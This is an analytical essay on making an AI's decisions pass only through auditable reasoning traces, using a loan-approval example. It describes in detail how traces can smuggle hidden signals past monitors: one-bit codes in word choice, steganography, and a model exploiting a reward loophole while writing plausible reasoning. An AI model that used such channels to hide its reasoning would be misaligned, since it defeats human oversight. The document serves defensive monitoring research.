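The most direct way to process the trace twice is to call the model twice. In the writing call, the model reads the application (X) and writes the trace (T). The bank's software saves the trace and discards everything else, including the key-value cache. In the deciding call, the model receives a fixed instruction, such as "Approve or refuse the loan described in these notes," followed by the trace. It computes every hidden state from the instruction and trace alone, and writes the decision (D).

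### The proof and its assumptions

Let R stand for the random numbers that the deciding call uses for sampling. Once the weights, the instruction and the software are fixed, the decision is a function of the trace and those numbers:

D = f(T, R).

If a tester sets the application to x and the trace to t, then

p(D = d | do(X = x), do(T = t)) = p(f(t, R) = d).

The right-hand side does not contain x, so the probability is the same for every application, which is the trace-only property. The argument doesn't depend on what f computes, so it holds for any weights, even those of a model trained to discriminate. An engineer only has to check what the software passes to the deciding call.

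That check has three parts. First, the deciding call must not reuse the writing call's cache for the trace. Servers often save time by reusing keys and values from earlier calls. This is harmless for the fixed instruction, which comes first and so has the same entries for every applicant, but reusing the entries for the trace would bring back the zip code information that the mask failed to block.

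Nothing else that reaches the deciding call may depend on the application. This rules out an instruction that varies by district, and a different model or a shorter list of permitted decisions for some applicants. It also rules out surrounding software that repeats the call for some applicants until it gets a refusal.

The deciding call's random numbers must be independent of both the application and the writing call. Suppose the software draws one number between 0 and 1 and uses it in both calls. In the writing call, a number below 0.999 produces "This applicant" for people from 12345 and "The applicant" for everyone else, and a higher number does the reverse. Among traces that start with "This applicant", the number is below 0.999 for everyone from 12345 and above it for everyone else. The two groups can therefore get different decisions after identical traces. A tester who inserts the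 trace by hand would miss this, because the number would no longer be related to the trace.

The bank can meet all these conditions with ordinary software, but getting good decisions is harder. A model that normally has the question in its context has little need to write down every fact the decision depends on, so its traces may be incomplete.

### Training a model to answer without the question

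Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, trained models to write traces that are enough on their own. "Markovian" is a term from probability theory for a process whose next step depends only on its current state, however it reached that state. Here the state is the trace. In the bank's notation, the probability of writing trace t and then giving answer d is

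p(t | x) · p(d | t),

and the same model supplies both factors. An ordinary model has p(d | x, t) as the second factor.

The training data consists of questions with known answers. For each question, the trained model writes a trace T, and a frozen copy of the original model writes a trace T′. If a is the correct answer, p the trained model's probability and p′ the original model's, the reward is

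ln p(a | T) − ln p′(a | T′).

If the correct answer has a probability of 60% after the new trace and 20% after the old one, the reward is ln 3, or about 1.1. The reward is higher when the new trace makes the correct answer easier to predict, whether or not that trace describes how the model reached the answer.

Ordinary training calculates how a small change to each weight would change the score, then adjusts the weights to improve it. That calculation cannot pass through the trace, because the model chooses each token by a random draw. A tiny change to a weight makes a token slightly more or less likely, but the token either stays the same or becomes a different one. Viteri and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning. The model wrote a batch of traces for the same question, and the software adjusted the weights to make traces with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less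 likely. The same weights also produce the answer, so a further adjustment made the model better at getting the answer from a given trace.

The researchers also penalized the model for writing traces that the original model would have been unlikely to write. The penalty is 0.1 times the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's distribution over traces has moved from the original one. It is meant to discourage private codes, which usually require odd text, but it does little against short codes. Suppose the original model opens half its traces with "This applicant" and half with "The applicant". A model that always picks the opening to match its verdict adds only 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07, to the training loss.

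The main results are for Llama 3.1 8B. GSM8K and SVAMP contain arithmetic word problems, ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. The last two columns compare a model that answers from the trace alone with one that had the same training but could also see the question when it answered.

| Task | Limit on trace, in tokens | Accuracy before training | Trained, trace only | Trained, trace and question |
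|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 100 | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 50 | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| MMLU | 150 | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| SVAMP | 50 | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| Sums of 15 numbers | 150 | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Average | | 19.2% | 66.6% | 70.2% |

Hiding the question lowered scores by 3.6 points on average. Only the differences on GSM8K and MMLU exceed statistical noise, and part of them may come from the training recipe. Without the further adjustment, Llama reached 62.2% on GSM8K from the trace alone, and a version with unnormalized rewards reached 62.8% on MMLU. Picking the best of several versions afterwards favors the method, though, because the model that could see the question had only one. The gains over the untrained model are less informative, because the test format probably lowered its scores. It got 21.4% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing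 among four options.

The deciding call may need to do very little in these tests. In one GSM8K question, the largest frog weighs 120 pounds, 10 times as much as the smallest, and the task is to find the difference. In its trace, the trained model divides 120 by 10, subtracts 12 from 120 and ends with the answer, 108 pounds, so the deciding call only has to copy the number. On a multiple-choice question, the deciding call never sees the options, so the trace has to repeat them or more or less give the answer.

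In many of these cases, the model therefore really decides during the writing call, when it can see the whole question. Viteri and colleagues accept that the model could work out the answer while reading the question and write the reasons afterwards. They claim only that the trace is sufficient for the answer.

### Damaged traces and other readers

To test how much the answers depend on the trace, Viteri and colleagues deleted tokens, replaced characters or digits, or cut off the beginning or the end, affecting between 20% and 100% of the trace. They then compared the losses of the model that answers from the trace alone with those of the model that also sees the question.

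On ARC-Challenge, the trace-only model lost an average of 25.0 percentage points more than the other model. The difference was 11.2 points on SVAMP, 5.3 on GSM8K and 4.4 on MMLU. On the sums it was −1.5, because both models relied heavily on the written steps, and each lost about half of its correct answers when 20% of the characters were replaced. The models also predicted how Wikipedia passages continue. With 20% of the trace damaged, the log probability of the true continuation fell by 0.24 more for the trace-only model. With all of it damaged, the log probability fell by 0.98 more, so the probability fell by an additional factor of about 2.7.

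The construction guarantees some of this. A deciding call that receives an empty trace has no basis for an answer, whereas a model that can see the question can reason from it again. The tests confirm that the decision depends on the trace, but they don't show that it depends on the reasons in the trace, since corrupting a one-word code would disrupt the decision just as easily.

On ARC-Challenge, cutting tokens from the beginning of the trace hurt the trace-only model 43.9 points more than the other model, while cutting them from the end hurt it only 6.9 points more. One plausible and worrying explanation is that the traces gave the answer, or something close to it, near the start, and that much of what followed contributed little to the answer.

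The other test used Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and the much older and weaker GPT-2 to predict answers from Llama's GSM8K traces. As Llama's training went on, its traces made the correct answer more predictable for these models as well as for Llama. Viteri and colleagues conclude that the traces contain reasoning in natural language, since GPT-2 could hardly decode a sophisticated cipher.

The evidence supports only the conclusion that the traces contain useful information in a form other models can read, and a plainly stated "108" would be enough to produce this result. The test also can't exclude a private code alongside the readable text, because other models would ignore it. The bank would learn more by comparing how well an independent model and the deciding model predict the decisions from the traces. If the independent model does much worse, the traces probably carry something that only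 the deciding model has learned to use.

### Later models and later training

Viteri and colleagues also trained Qwen3 4B, a 2025 model half the size of Llama 3.1 8B. Its accuracy from the trace alone rose from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K, from 39.8% to 85.0% on ARC-Challenge and from 31.8% to 60.5% on MMLU. It rose only from 0% to 0.5% on the sums, where Llama reached 98%. The method evidently doesn't work equally well for every model and task. These are also all small models by late-2026 standards.

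More recent methods train directly for traces that help a monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) concentrates training on a model's least informative traces. The method uses no feedback from a monitor, so the model does not learn to evade a particular one. It improved predictions of safety-related behavior on three benchmarks. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes the limits of two other methods from the same year. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can make traces more informative, but only as a side effect that depends strongly on the mix of training data. Counterfactual simulation training, which teaches models to predict outcomes under changed conditions, covers only questions with two options.

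Such training could make the auditor's job easier, but it leaves the zip code in the model's context when it decides.

### Reasoning in chunks

Research on long reasoning now commonly uses fresh contexts for a different reason, to reduce computation. Each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so computation grows roughly with the square of the trace's length. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called Delethink that avoids this growth. The model reasons for up to 8,000 tokens, and the software then clears the context. The next chunk starts with the original question, the first 100 tokens of the first chunk and the last 4,000 tokens of the chunk just finished. The software also clears the cache and recomputes it from this text, which takes little time because a model processes existing text much faster than it writes new text.

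With five chunks, the model can reason for 24,000 tokens with at most about 8,000 of them in context at a time. Aghajohari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way, and on competition mathematics it matched or beat a model trained with unbroken 24,000-token traces. They estimate that, for traces averaging 94,000 tokens, chunking would cut training time on one H100 processor from 27 months to 7. Larger models performed well with the resets even without this training. GPT-OSS 120B, working in 16,000-token chunks, solved 161 questions on a graduate-level science benchmark, compared with 159 in an unbroken trace.

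Resets guarantee that deleted reasoning can affect the next chunk only through the text carried forward. The proof is the same as for the two-call construction. Let q be the question, s the text that the software carries forward and e the earlier reasoning that it deletes. The next chunk is a function of q, s and fresh random numbers, so changing e while q and s stay fixed has no effect on it. A plan that the model formed in the deleted reasoning can therefore survive only if the carried text conveys it.

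Sliding-window attention, which lets each position attend only to a fixed number of recent ones, is not equivalent to a fresh context because it has no reset. As Aghajohari and colleagues point out, older information can persist in the hidden states of the tokens still in the window.

Delethink doesn't ensure that the bank's decision depends only on the carried text, though, because every chunk receives the question again. If the question is a loan application, the model can see the zip code when it writes its decision, even if the carried text omits it. The bank would have to supply the application only to the first chunk. Later chunks could then use only the information about the applicant that the carried text preserved.

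A short text can't always preserve enough information. Crosswords are a hard case because the solver has to remember every word already in the grid. Without training to work with resets, GPT-OSS 120B and a Qwen3 model did about as well with resets as without them on 7 × 7 puzzles, but resets made them noticeably worse on 14 × 14 puzzles.

### Summaries that replace the history

Keeping the last few thousand tokens is crude, and two 2026 systems carry forward a written summary instead. *InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang et al., 2026) lets the model decide when to stop and summarize, and the next round receives only the original question and the latest summary. After reinforcement learning, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 50.9% of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 38.8% for the same model trained on unbroken traces.

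Yan and colleagues also swapped summaries between models. Before reinforcement learning, replacing the model's summaries with another model's raised accuracy from 29.5% to 32.4%. After reinforcement learning, the same replacement lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 48.4%. An ordinary reasoning model also used the trained model's summaries less effectively than the trained model did.

The trained model may simply have learned which facts it will need next. Or it may have started to develop conventions that other readers don't share, which would weaken the claim that a monitor can understand the text. We can't tell which from a difference of 2.5 points, but the difference suggests that other readers' success in Viteri and colleagues' tests may not carry over to models that write summaries for themselves over many rounds.

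Cao and Xie (2026), in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, use a separate model as the summarizer. After every 4,096 tokens, the summarizer condenses the reasoning into at most 512 tokens, and the solver continues from the question, the summaries and the last 128 tokens of its own text. To train the summarizer, Cao and Xie first let the solver continue from its full reasoning. They then reward summaries that lead the solver to give those continuations a probability similar to the one it gives them with the full reasoning. The training needs no correct answers and no stronger model.

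In one test, a small solver worked through 64 unrelated multiplications. In an unbroken trace it got 46.9% right and almost none of the last few. With a trained summarizer it got 82.2% right, compared with 74.0% when the software just copied the last 256 tokens. On competition mathematics and logic puzzles, the trained summarizer beat unbroken reasoning in all nine settings, by up to 7.7 points. Delethink and Reasoning Cache, a method in which the model makes repeated full attempts and passes notes between them, each did slightly better than the trained summarizer in one or two settings and clearly worse in others.

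Cao and Xie also checked each summary against the reasoning it replaced. On mathematics with the larger solver, about 30% of the items in the untrained summarizer's output were missing from the reasoning or contradicted it. Training cut this to 7%. Even the trained summarizer kept only 27% of the items in the original reasoning.

A monitor that reads such a summary therefore gets an incomplete and occasionally false account of the earlier reasoning. The guarantee still holds because it covers only what happens after the summary. Suppose the bank's software supplies the application only once, and a summary then records debts of $2,000 when the form lists $12,000. Later reasoning can use only the wrong figure, and the monitor can read that figure in the summary. Cao and Xie saw an error spread this way with Reasoning Cache, when a mistaken conclusion that a puzzle had no solution entered the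 notes and reappeared in later attempts.

### Resets in agents and conversations

AI agents that work for hours produce more text than a model can take in at once, so their software often replaces earlier text with a summary. Whether this counts as a reset depends on what else the software passes on. *DeReAct* (2026) describes an agent with separate modules for proposing commands, checking them and managing the context. After each accepted command, the context manager replaces the previous account of the situation with a new one that contains only facts supported by the results and leaves out the proposing module's unverified reasoning.

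The proposing module receives a window of the raw execution history, containing the earliest and most recent steps, as well as the context manager's account. A monitor that read only the account would miss whatever the agent took from that history. It would have to read both, along with any files that the agent wrote earlier and can reopen.

DeepSeek-R1, a released model, has a simpler reset. According to *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026), it does not use its reasoning from earlier rounds of a conversation, so each new round of reasoning depends only on the user's messages and the model's visible replies. An idea that appeared only in one round's private reasoning can reach the next only through the wording of a reply. This holds only if the software recomputes the hidden states of the old replies.

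### What reopens the route

Retaining the cache is the most tempting way to break the guarantee, because it improves performance. Kontonis and colleagues found that their smaller model lost 15 points of accuracy without the cache, and they present the retained information as an advantage over methods that restart from text. In their tests with a hidden passcode, most of the leaked signal was in the deeper layers. A probe on a summary that could not attend to the passcode recovered 26.5% of the digits from the smaller model's last layer, but only 10.8%, about chance, from its fourth layer. Checking only the early layers could therefore miss the leak.

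Passing a cache from one agent to another has the same effect. If the bank's writing agent sends its cached keys and values to a deciding agent instead of sending the text, the second agent starts with numbers that the first computed while reading the application. Using two agents, or even two companies' servers, makes no difference unless the receiver recomputes everything from the text.

Some systems store memory as lists of numbers from the start. *Register Tokens for Bounded-State Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that generate text by refining a whole block at a time rather than writing from left to right. Between chunks, the software deletes the text but carries over the contents of a few fixed positions, called registers, into the next chunk. The paper's stated reason for using registers is that a text-only memory can hold no more than its tokens can express.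 Although each chunk starts with no earlier text, a monitor who reads all the text in such a system learns nothing directly about what the registers carry.

An agent's long-term memory may also use lists of numbers only as an index for finding stored passages. The deciding call then receives only text, but the application may affect which passages it receives. The bank would have to treat the retrieved passages as part of the trace and show them to the auditor.

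### Whether the trace has to repeat everything

One objection to fresh contexts is that they encourage the model to copy the whole application into the trace, because the deciding call can't look anything up.

The usual reply is that a length limit forces the model to select what to keep. In their Wikipedia experiments, Viteri and colleagues had the model read 200 tokens, write a trace of at most 50 and then predict the next 100, which left no room to copy the passage. On the question-answering tasks, the limit was often longer than the question, so it could not prevent copying. For these tasks, the researchers argue instead that hard questions require more computation than the model can do while reading, so it has to use the trace for working. The frog problem fits this account, since its trace repeats the two relevant facts and the rest is arithmetic.

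Limiting the trace's length doesn't ensure that it contains reasons. After training, the model's trace for a Wikipedia passage on cell death was mostly a condensed copy of the opening sentences. That may be the best preparation for predicting the next few lines, but it doesn't explain why the model predicts what it does.

Tight limits also remove information the decision needs. Cao and Xie found that Delethink did worse than an unbroken trace on a box-pushing puzzle, apparently because the carried text often omitted the positions of the goals. The bank's deciding call might similarly lack a date or a debt. It could request the missing item without breaking the guarantee, as long as the software added the request and the reply to the trace.

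A token limit also doesn't stop the zip code from influencing what the model selects. A limit of 150 tokens would keep out most of a 2,000-token application, but the model could still state the zip code in a few tokens, or encode it in its choice of opening words without using any extra tokens.

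## How much hidden information free text can carry

Even if the bank has built the two-call system correctly, so that the deciding call receives nothing about an applicant except the text of the trace, that text can carry more information than a reader notices. Quantitative information flow, a branch of security research that measures leaks in bits, provides limits on how much the text can carry.

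### Measuring a leak

Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, starts from the idea that

initial uncertainty = information leaked + remaining uncertainty.

He measures uncertainty by the chance that an observer guesses the secret correctly in one try. Let H be the secret and L the program's output. V(H) is the observer's chance before seeing the output, and V(H | L) is the average chance afterwards. The leak in bits is

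log₂ V(H | L) − log₂ V(H),

so each doubling of the observer's chance counts as one bit.

If the program is deterministic and all secrets are equally likely, the leak is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs. A password checker has two outputs, accept and reject, so it leaks one bit. Otherwise, that logarithm is an upper limit. V(H | L) is a sum with one term for each output, and no term can exceed V(H), so a program with ten possible outputs can multiply the observer's chance of guessing the secret by at most ten.

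Most earlier work used Shannon's measure, which averages over all cases. Smith shows how this can mislead by comparing two programs that each handle a 64-bit secret. The first publishes the whole secret if its last three bits are all zero, and otherwise publishes the number 1. The second always publishes the last nine bits. By Shannon's measure, the first leaks about 8.2 bits and the second leaks 9, so the first looks slightly safer. Yet the first reveals the entire secret one time in eight, while the second leaves an observer a one in 2⁵⁵ chance of guessing it. By Smith's measure, the first program leaks about 61 bits.

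The bank could make the same mistake with its traces. The average leak can be low even if the model reveals everything about a few applicants and nothing about the rest.

### Counting the bits in a trace

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a trace of 1,000 tokens can take 128,000¹⁰⁰⁰ different forms, so it can carry at most about 17,000 bits, or 2 kilobytes.

Almost all of those forms are gibberish. If the trace has to read naturally, the model can choose only among wordings that an ordinary writer might have used. If there are, on average, two equally good ways to continue at each token, the ceiling falls to 1,000 bits. The real figure varies with the subject, since a description of a person can be worded in many ways, while a line of arithmetic leaves almost no choice. The content that the monitor is supposed to read also takes up much of this capacity.

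The table shows how many 1,000-token traces it would take to carry various things under each ceiling.

| Hidden content | Size in bits | Traces needed, any tokens | Traces needed, natural wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| An approve-or-refuse signal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A five-digit zip code | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| A 1-gigabyte customer database | 8 billion | 470,000 | 8 million |
| The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model | 1.1 trillion | 66 million | 1.1 billion |

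Capacity limits are therefore a real defense against smuggling bulk data. If the bank produced 10,000 traces a year, leaking the database through them would take at least 47 years, even if every token were stolen data.

A small fixed vocabulary reduces how much hidden information a trace can carry, but can't bring it below one bit without making the trace useless. A trace needs at least two possible forms to give the auditor any information, and two forms are enough to carry a hidden bit.

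How much harm one bit does depends on what information the deciding stage needs. If all 100,000 five-digit codes are equally likely, one bit improves the chance of guessing an applicant's code from 1 in 100,000 to at most 2 in 100,000. But if the stage only needs to distinguish applicants who live in the half of the city that the bank used to favor from those who don't, one bit is enough.

Small leaks can also add up. Smith compares asking whether a secret number equals a particular guess with asking whether it is larger than the guess. Each answer leaks one bit by his measure. But after 20 questions, the first method sorts the possible secrets into at most 21 groups, while the second can sort them into more than a million. As with CaMeL's untracked retry loop, limiting each trace therefore does not limit the whole system.

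### Codes that nobody designed

Lampson's program and its owner had to agree in advance on how to hide data in the bill, but a trained system can develop a code without anyone intending it. If engineers reward the system for correct final decisions, training strengthens any pattern in the writing stage's text that helps the deciding stage, whether or not a person would recognize the pattern as meaningful.

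An early example is *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017), which studied two neural networks trained together. (Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent.) One network turned aerial photographs into maps, and the other turned maps back into photographs. Training rewarded them for making maps that looked real and for reconstructing the original photograph from the map.

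The second network restored details of the photograph that were not visible in the map, such as a pattern of black dots on a white roof that the map showed as plain gray. The first network had stored the dots in the map as variations in brightness too faint for people to see. Noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 disrupted the reconstruction almost completely, as did saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail. Smoother noise had little effect, which suggests that most of the information was in the faint signal and not in the visible map.

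The second network adapted too. As training went on, the researchers could make it produce a photograph of their choice with smaller and smaller changes to a map.

Nobody had asked for a hidden message, but the two rewards conflicted. A realistic map contains less information than the photograph, yet the map had to contain enough to rebuild it. The bank would create a similar conflict if it rewarded both accurate decisions and short, natural-sounding traces, but the decisions needed more information than a short trace could openly state. Chu and colleagues suggest giving the extra information a separate place, such as an additional image channel. For the bank, that would mean allowing traces long enough to state everything the decision needs.

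Hidden codes are harder to learn in text than in images. Training could adjust CycleGAN's hidden signal smoothly, pixel by pixel. Sampling tokens rules that out, so reinforcement learning has to find a code by trial and error. That makes long codes unlikely, but a one-bit code could start from a slight tendency to describe applicants from one district differently.

### Whether anyone can read it

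Noninterference can't distinguish a readable trace from a coded one, and a theory that covers readability has to include a reader. A fixed code, like the one that added 10 to every number in Levy and colleagues' Catalan example, would preserve the trace-only property. It would also leave Smith's measure of the leak unchanged, because the number of possible traces would stay the same.

A 2025 workshop paper, *Information-Theoretic Conditions for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability and Methods for Improving It*, gives two necessary conditions for successful monitoring. The trace must contain enough information about what the monitor is looking for, and the monitor must be able to extract it. The sole-route guarantee helps only with the first condition, because it requires information that affects the decision to pass through the text.

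The full version of the analysis is Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. They consider an attribute Y of the model's output, such as whether a refusal breaks the bank's lending rules. Let δ be the improvement in a perfect monitor's accuracy when it reads the trace T as well as the application X. They prove that

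0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; T | X)),

where I(Y; T | X) is the information that the trace adds about Y for someone who already has the application. If the trace adds nothing about Y, reading it can't help this monitor.

The trace must be informative about the property being monitored, not just about the output in general. Suppose the model writes a refusal letter, and the trace determines only whether the letter is formal or friendly. The trace then adds information about the output but none about whether the refusal broke the rules.

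This result has two limits for the bank. A perfect monitor knows the model's exact probabilities, so if the model always wrote the same trace for a given application, the trace would add nothing to what that monitor could already work out, though a real auditor could still learn a lot from it. Also, whether the zip code caused a refusal is not an attribute of the output, because that depends on what the model would have done with a different zip code.

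Anwar, Bakker and colleagues explain the shortfall of real monitors by two kinds of error. The information gap is the monitor's error in predicting the model's output after a particular trace. The elicitation error is its error in judging the monitored attribute even when given the output. A private code widens the information gap. The researchers expect elicitation error to matter more for current models, for example when a plausible excuse in the trace leads a monitor to judge that nothing is wrong.

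### Keeping to ordinary language

One defense is to penalize traces that depart from ordinary text. This discourages elaborate codes, but Viteri and colleagues' penalty would barely change if a model chose between two common openings to hide information.

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) describes a deeper problem with inspecting text for oddities. Classical detection compares a suspect message with a sample of innocent ones, but to collect innocent traces, an auditor would already have to know which traces hide something. Hidden content can look entirely normal, and strange wording can be a harmless by-product of training. Some codes even produce text with exactly the same statistics as ordinary text, so no test of the text alone can find them.

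Overall statistics are not enough to detect the code in the bank's example. If half of all traces open with "This applicant" and half with "The applicant", the collection looks normal even when the district determines the opening. To rule out the code, the bank would have to run its model and a trusted one on the same applications and find that both produce the same distribution of traces for each application. But a model that matched the trusted one exactly would have gained nothing from its training.

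### Rewording the trace

The bank could instead have another model paraphrase each trace before passing it to the deciding call. Like JPEG compression in the CycleGAN experiment, this destroys signals that depend on exact form. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) cites earlier work suggesting that paraphrasing and monitoring can both be effective against hidden reasoning.

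But a good paraphrase preserves meaning, and meaning can carry the signal. If the trace mentions a missed payment only for applicants from 12345, so will the paraphrase. Changing "modest" to "limited" and "adequate" to "sufficient" leaves the difference between the districts intact. Even a paraphrase that destroyed 99.9% of a 1,000-bit channel would leave one bit.

The rewriting model may also drop a figure or a qualification, and the deciding call cannot detect the omission. If the bank gives the rewriting model access to the application to prevent such errors, the application can influence the text in another way.

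### Using a different reader

A private code works only if the deciding model can decode it. The bank could therefore give the decision to a model that never trained with the writer. Viteri and colleagues found that other models can use such traces, although the bank might lose some accuracy. Changing the deciding model would defeat conventions that the two stages had developed together, but not a signal that relies on ordinary meanings, because any competent reader would take "modest" as worse than "adequate".

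For monitoring, the argument can reverse, because an unrelated model may misread the writer's private conventions, whereas the writer itself has no information gap. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues use this to explain an earlier finding that a model trained to hide information in its traces was its own best monitor. The bank would then have to rely on the suspect model to report what it found.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues propose using both kinds of reader and measuring the difference, which they call the steganographic gap. Suppose the deciding model predicts the system's decisions correctly 50% of the time without the trace and 90% of the time with it, while an independent model of similar ability improves only from 50% to 70%. The trace raises the first model's accuracy by 40 percentage points and the second's by 20, so the gap is 20 points. Half of the trace's usable information is therefore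 available only to the deciding model.

The method doesn't require anyone to decipher the code or define normal text, but it needs an independent model about as capable as the deciding model. A weaker model could produce a gap just by failing to follow difficult reasoning. The method would also find no gap for the missed payment, because both models can read it equally well.

Training can help with readability, but it can also reward reasoning that hides information. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a loophole that gave any negative answer full marks, and they also rewarded it for satisfying a monitor. The model learned to exploit the loophole while writing reasoning that looked genuine. Adding a reward for traces that made the output more predictable reduced this behavior, and the traces stayed legible. However, this reward uses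 the model's own probabilities to measure predictability, so a private code could score as well as plain English.

### What current models can do

Researchers distinguish hiding a message from hiding a computation. A model hiding a message only has to conceal something it already knows, whereas a model reasoning steganographically has to work through a problem in text that appears to be about something else, using the hidden intermediate results as it goes. The broader term "encoded reasoning" also covers obviously unintelligible text, which a monitor could at least flag.

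*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) compared three ways of teaching models to hide messages, to reason in openly unintelligible text, and to reason steganographically. Models learned the first two abilities under all three methods. On most tasks, they learned steganographic reasoning only from direct training on examples, which took at least twice as much training as learning to hide messages. On one visible task that made hiding information especially convenient, they learned steganographic reasoning under all three methods. *NEST* (Karpov, 2026) likewise found that frontier models could not sustain hidden reasoning inside innocuous text.

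OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on September 3 with GPT-6 Astra, similarly reports no evidence of steganographic reasoning in that model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one of the tests behind this finding. While doing a programming task, Astra had to secretly solve a mathematics problem that normally required 1,000 to 32,000 tokens of output. It could solve the problems, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions caught it every time.

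This is good evidence that Astra can't hide long calculations of that kind. The monitor had an advantage, though, because it was told to look for irrelevant mathematics. Reasoning about a loan hidden inside visible reasoning about the same loan would stand out much less.

The bank's problem is a hidden message, and that message can be a single bit, because a model can read a zip code and form a verdict without writing anything. Schulz and colleagues think something similar happened in their failed cases, where models seemed to work out the first few steps internally and hide only the results. The more a model can do without written reasoning, the more it can reduce to a short message. OpenAI reports that Astra can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could.

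Astra also has much more control over what its traces contain. When OpenAI gave models instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, Astra complied in 60.9% of traces between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, Astra was told not to reason about a trivia question. Its trace described sunlight on a wooden desk, and it still answered correctly. In a trace-only system, the deciding call would receive only that description, so it could not work out the answer from the question. The restriction would therefore reveal that the trace lacked the information needed to answer, but training under it would also reward putting the answer into the description.

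Reasoning traces are becoming less readable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that many properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

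One result in the Astra system card is especially close to the bank's case. On a set of health questions, a planted change to the input shifted the model's answers, but its traces gave reasons that appeared unrelated to the change. An ordinary-sounding rationale was enough to hide the change's influence, without steganography. In a trace-only system, the change could have affected the answers only by altering the traces, but an auditor might have had to compare many traces to find out how.

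## Typed channels built from concept labels, fixed choices and programs

The bank could leave far less room for a hidden signal by replacing the written reasons with a form. The writing call would read the application and answer ten yes-or-no questions, such as "Has the applicant missed a payment in the past year?" The deciding call would receive only the completed form, which would make the connection between the two calls a typed channel.

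### What a type limits

A field with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits, so a yes-or-no field carries at most one bit and a choice among eight options at most three. A form with ten yes-or-no fields can be filled in 1,024 ways, so it carries at most 10 bits, compared with 17,000 for a 1,000-token trace. Ten bits are too few to identify one of 100,000 equally likely zip codes, but enough to narrow an applicant's code to a group of about 98.

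Allowing "unknown" as a third answer on the form raises this limit to 15.8 bits. The order of the answers can also carry information. Ten fields have 3,628,800 possible orders, which adds 21.8 bits unless the bank's software puts the answers back in a fixed order.

Constrained decoding enforces the form while the model writes. Before drawing each token, the software sets the probability of every token that would break the form to zero and rescales the rest. Most model providers offer this as a feature called structured outputs. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) uses it to restrict what one AI agent can tell another. Constrained decoding guarantees that an answer fits the form, but the answer may still be false. Suppose the model would have written "unclear" 96% of the time, "yes" 3% and "no" 1%. If the form allows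 only "yes" and "no", the software draws "yes" 75% of the time, and nobody who reads the form can tell that the model was unsure.

The 10-bit limit applies to one form. If the deciding call can use a second form to get ten more answers about the same applicant, the two forms together carry 20 bits, enough to identify the zip code. An agent that received 100 such forms could get 1,000 bits, about as much as from a 1,000-token trace in natural wording. The bank therefore has to limit the number of calls as well as the form.

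Even one form can carry the single bit that distinguishes 12345 from everywhere else. Whether it does depends on how the model fills in the fields.

### Concept bottleneck models

Researchers have studied a similar design in image classifiers since 2020, when Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models. One neural network predicts named concepts from an image, and a second network predicts the answer from those concepts alone. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of identifying a bird's species from features such as a striped belly or a pointed beak. A user can read the concepts, correct a wrong one and see how the answer changes.

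The first network produces a probability for each concept. A "soft" model passes on the probability itself, such as 0.83, while a "hard" model rounds it to yes or no.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed how much a soft value can reveal. They used images of handwritten digits and two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", but removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct value of both concepts was "no" for every image. They trained the first network to predict the concepts and the second to tell from the two probabilities whether the digit was odd or even. Half the digits were odd, so guessing would score 50%, but the second network scored 69%.

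It could do this because the probabilities differed between images. A network's probability for "is a 4" depends on how far the image is from the boundary between 4s and everything else, so different digits tend to get different values. The "is a 4" scores correlated strongly with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone predicted odd or even 86% of the time. Someone who read the concepts would learn only that the digit was neither a 4 nor a 5.

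### Measuring leakage

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as the information that the soft concepts add about the answer for someone who already has the hard ones. If Y is the correct answer, C the hard concepts and Ĉ the soft ones, the leakage is

I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C).

In the digit experiment, the hard concepts are the same for every image, so H(Y | C) is one bit. A network that is right 69% of the time leaves at most about 0.89 bits of uncertainty. The soft concepts therefore leak at least about 0.11 bits about whether the digit is odd or even.

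A model can have a low leakage score and still bypass its concepts when it predicts the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs using related scores. One of them, ECBM, has almost no leakage because it predicts the answer from the image, so its concepts don't have to carry information for the prediction.

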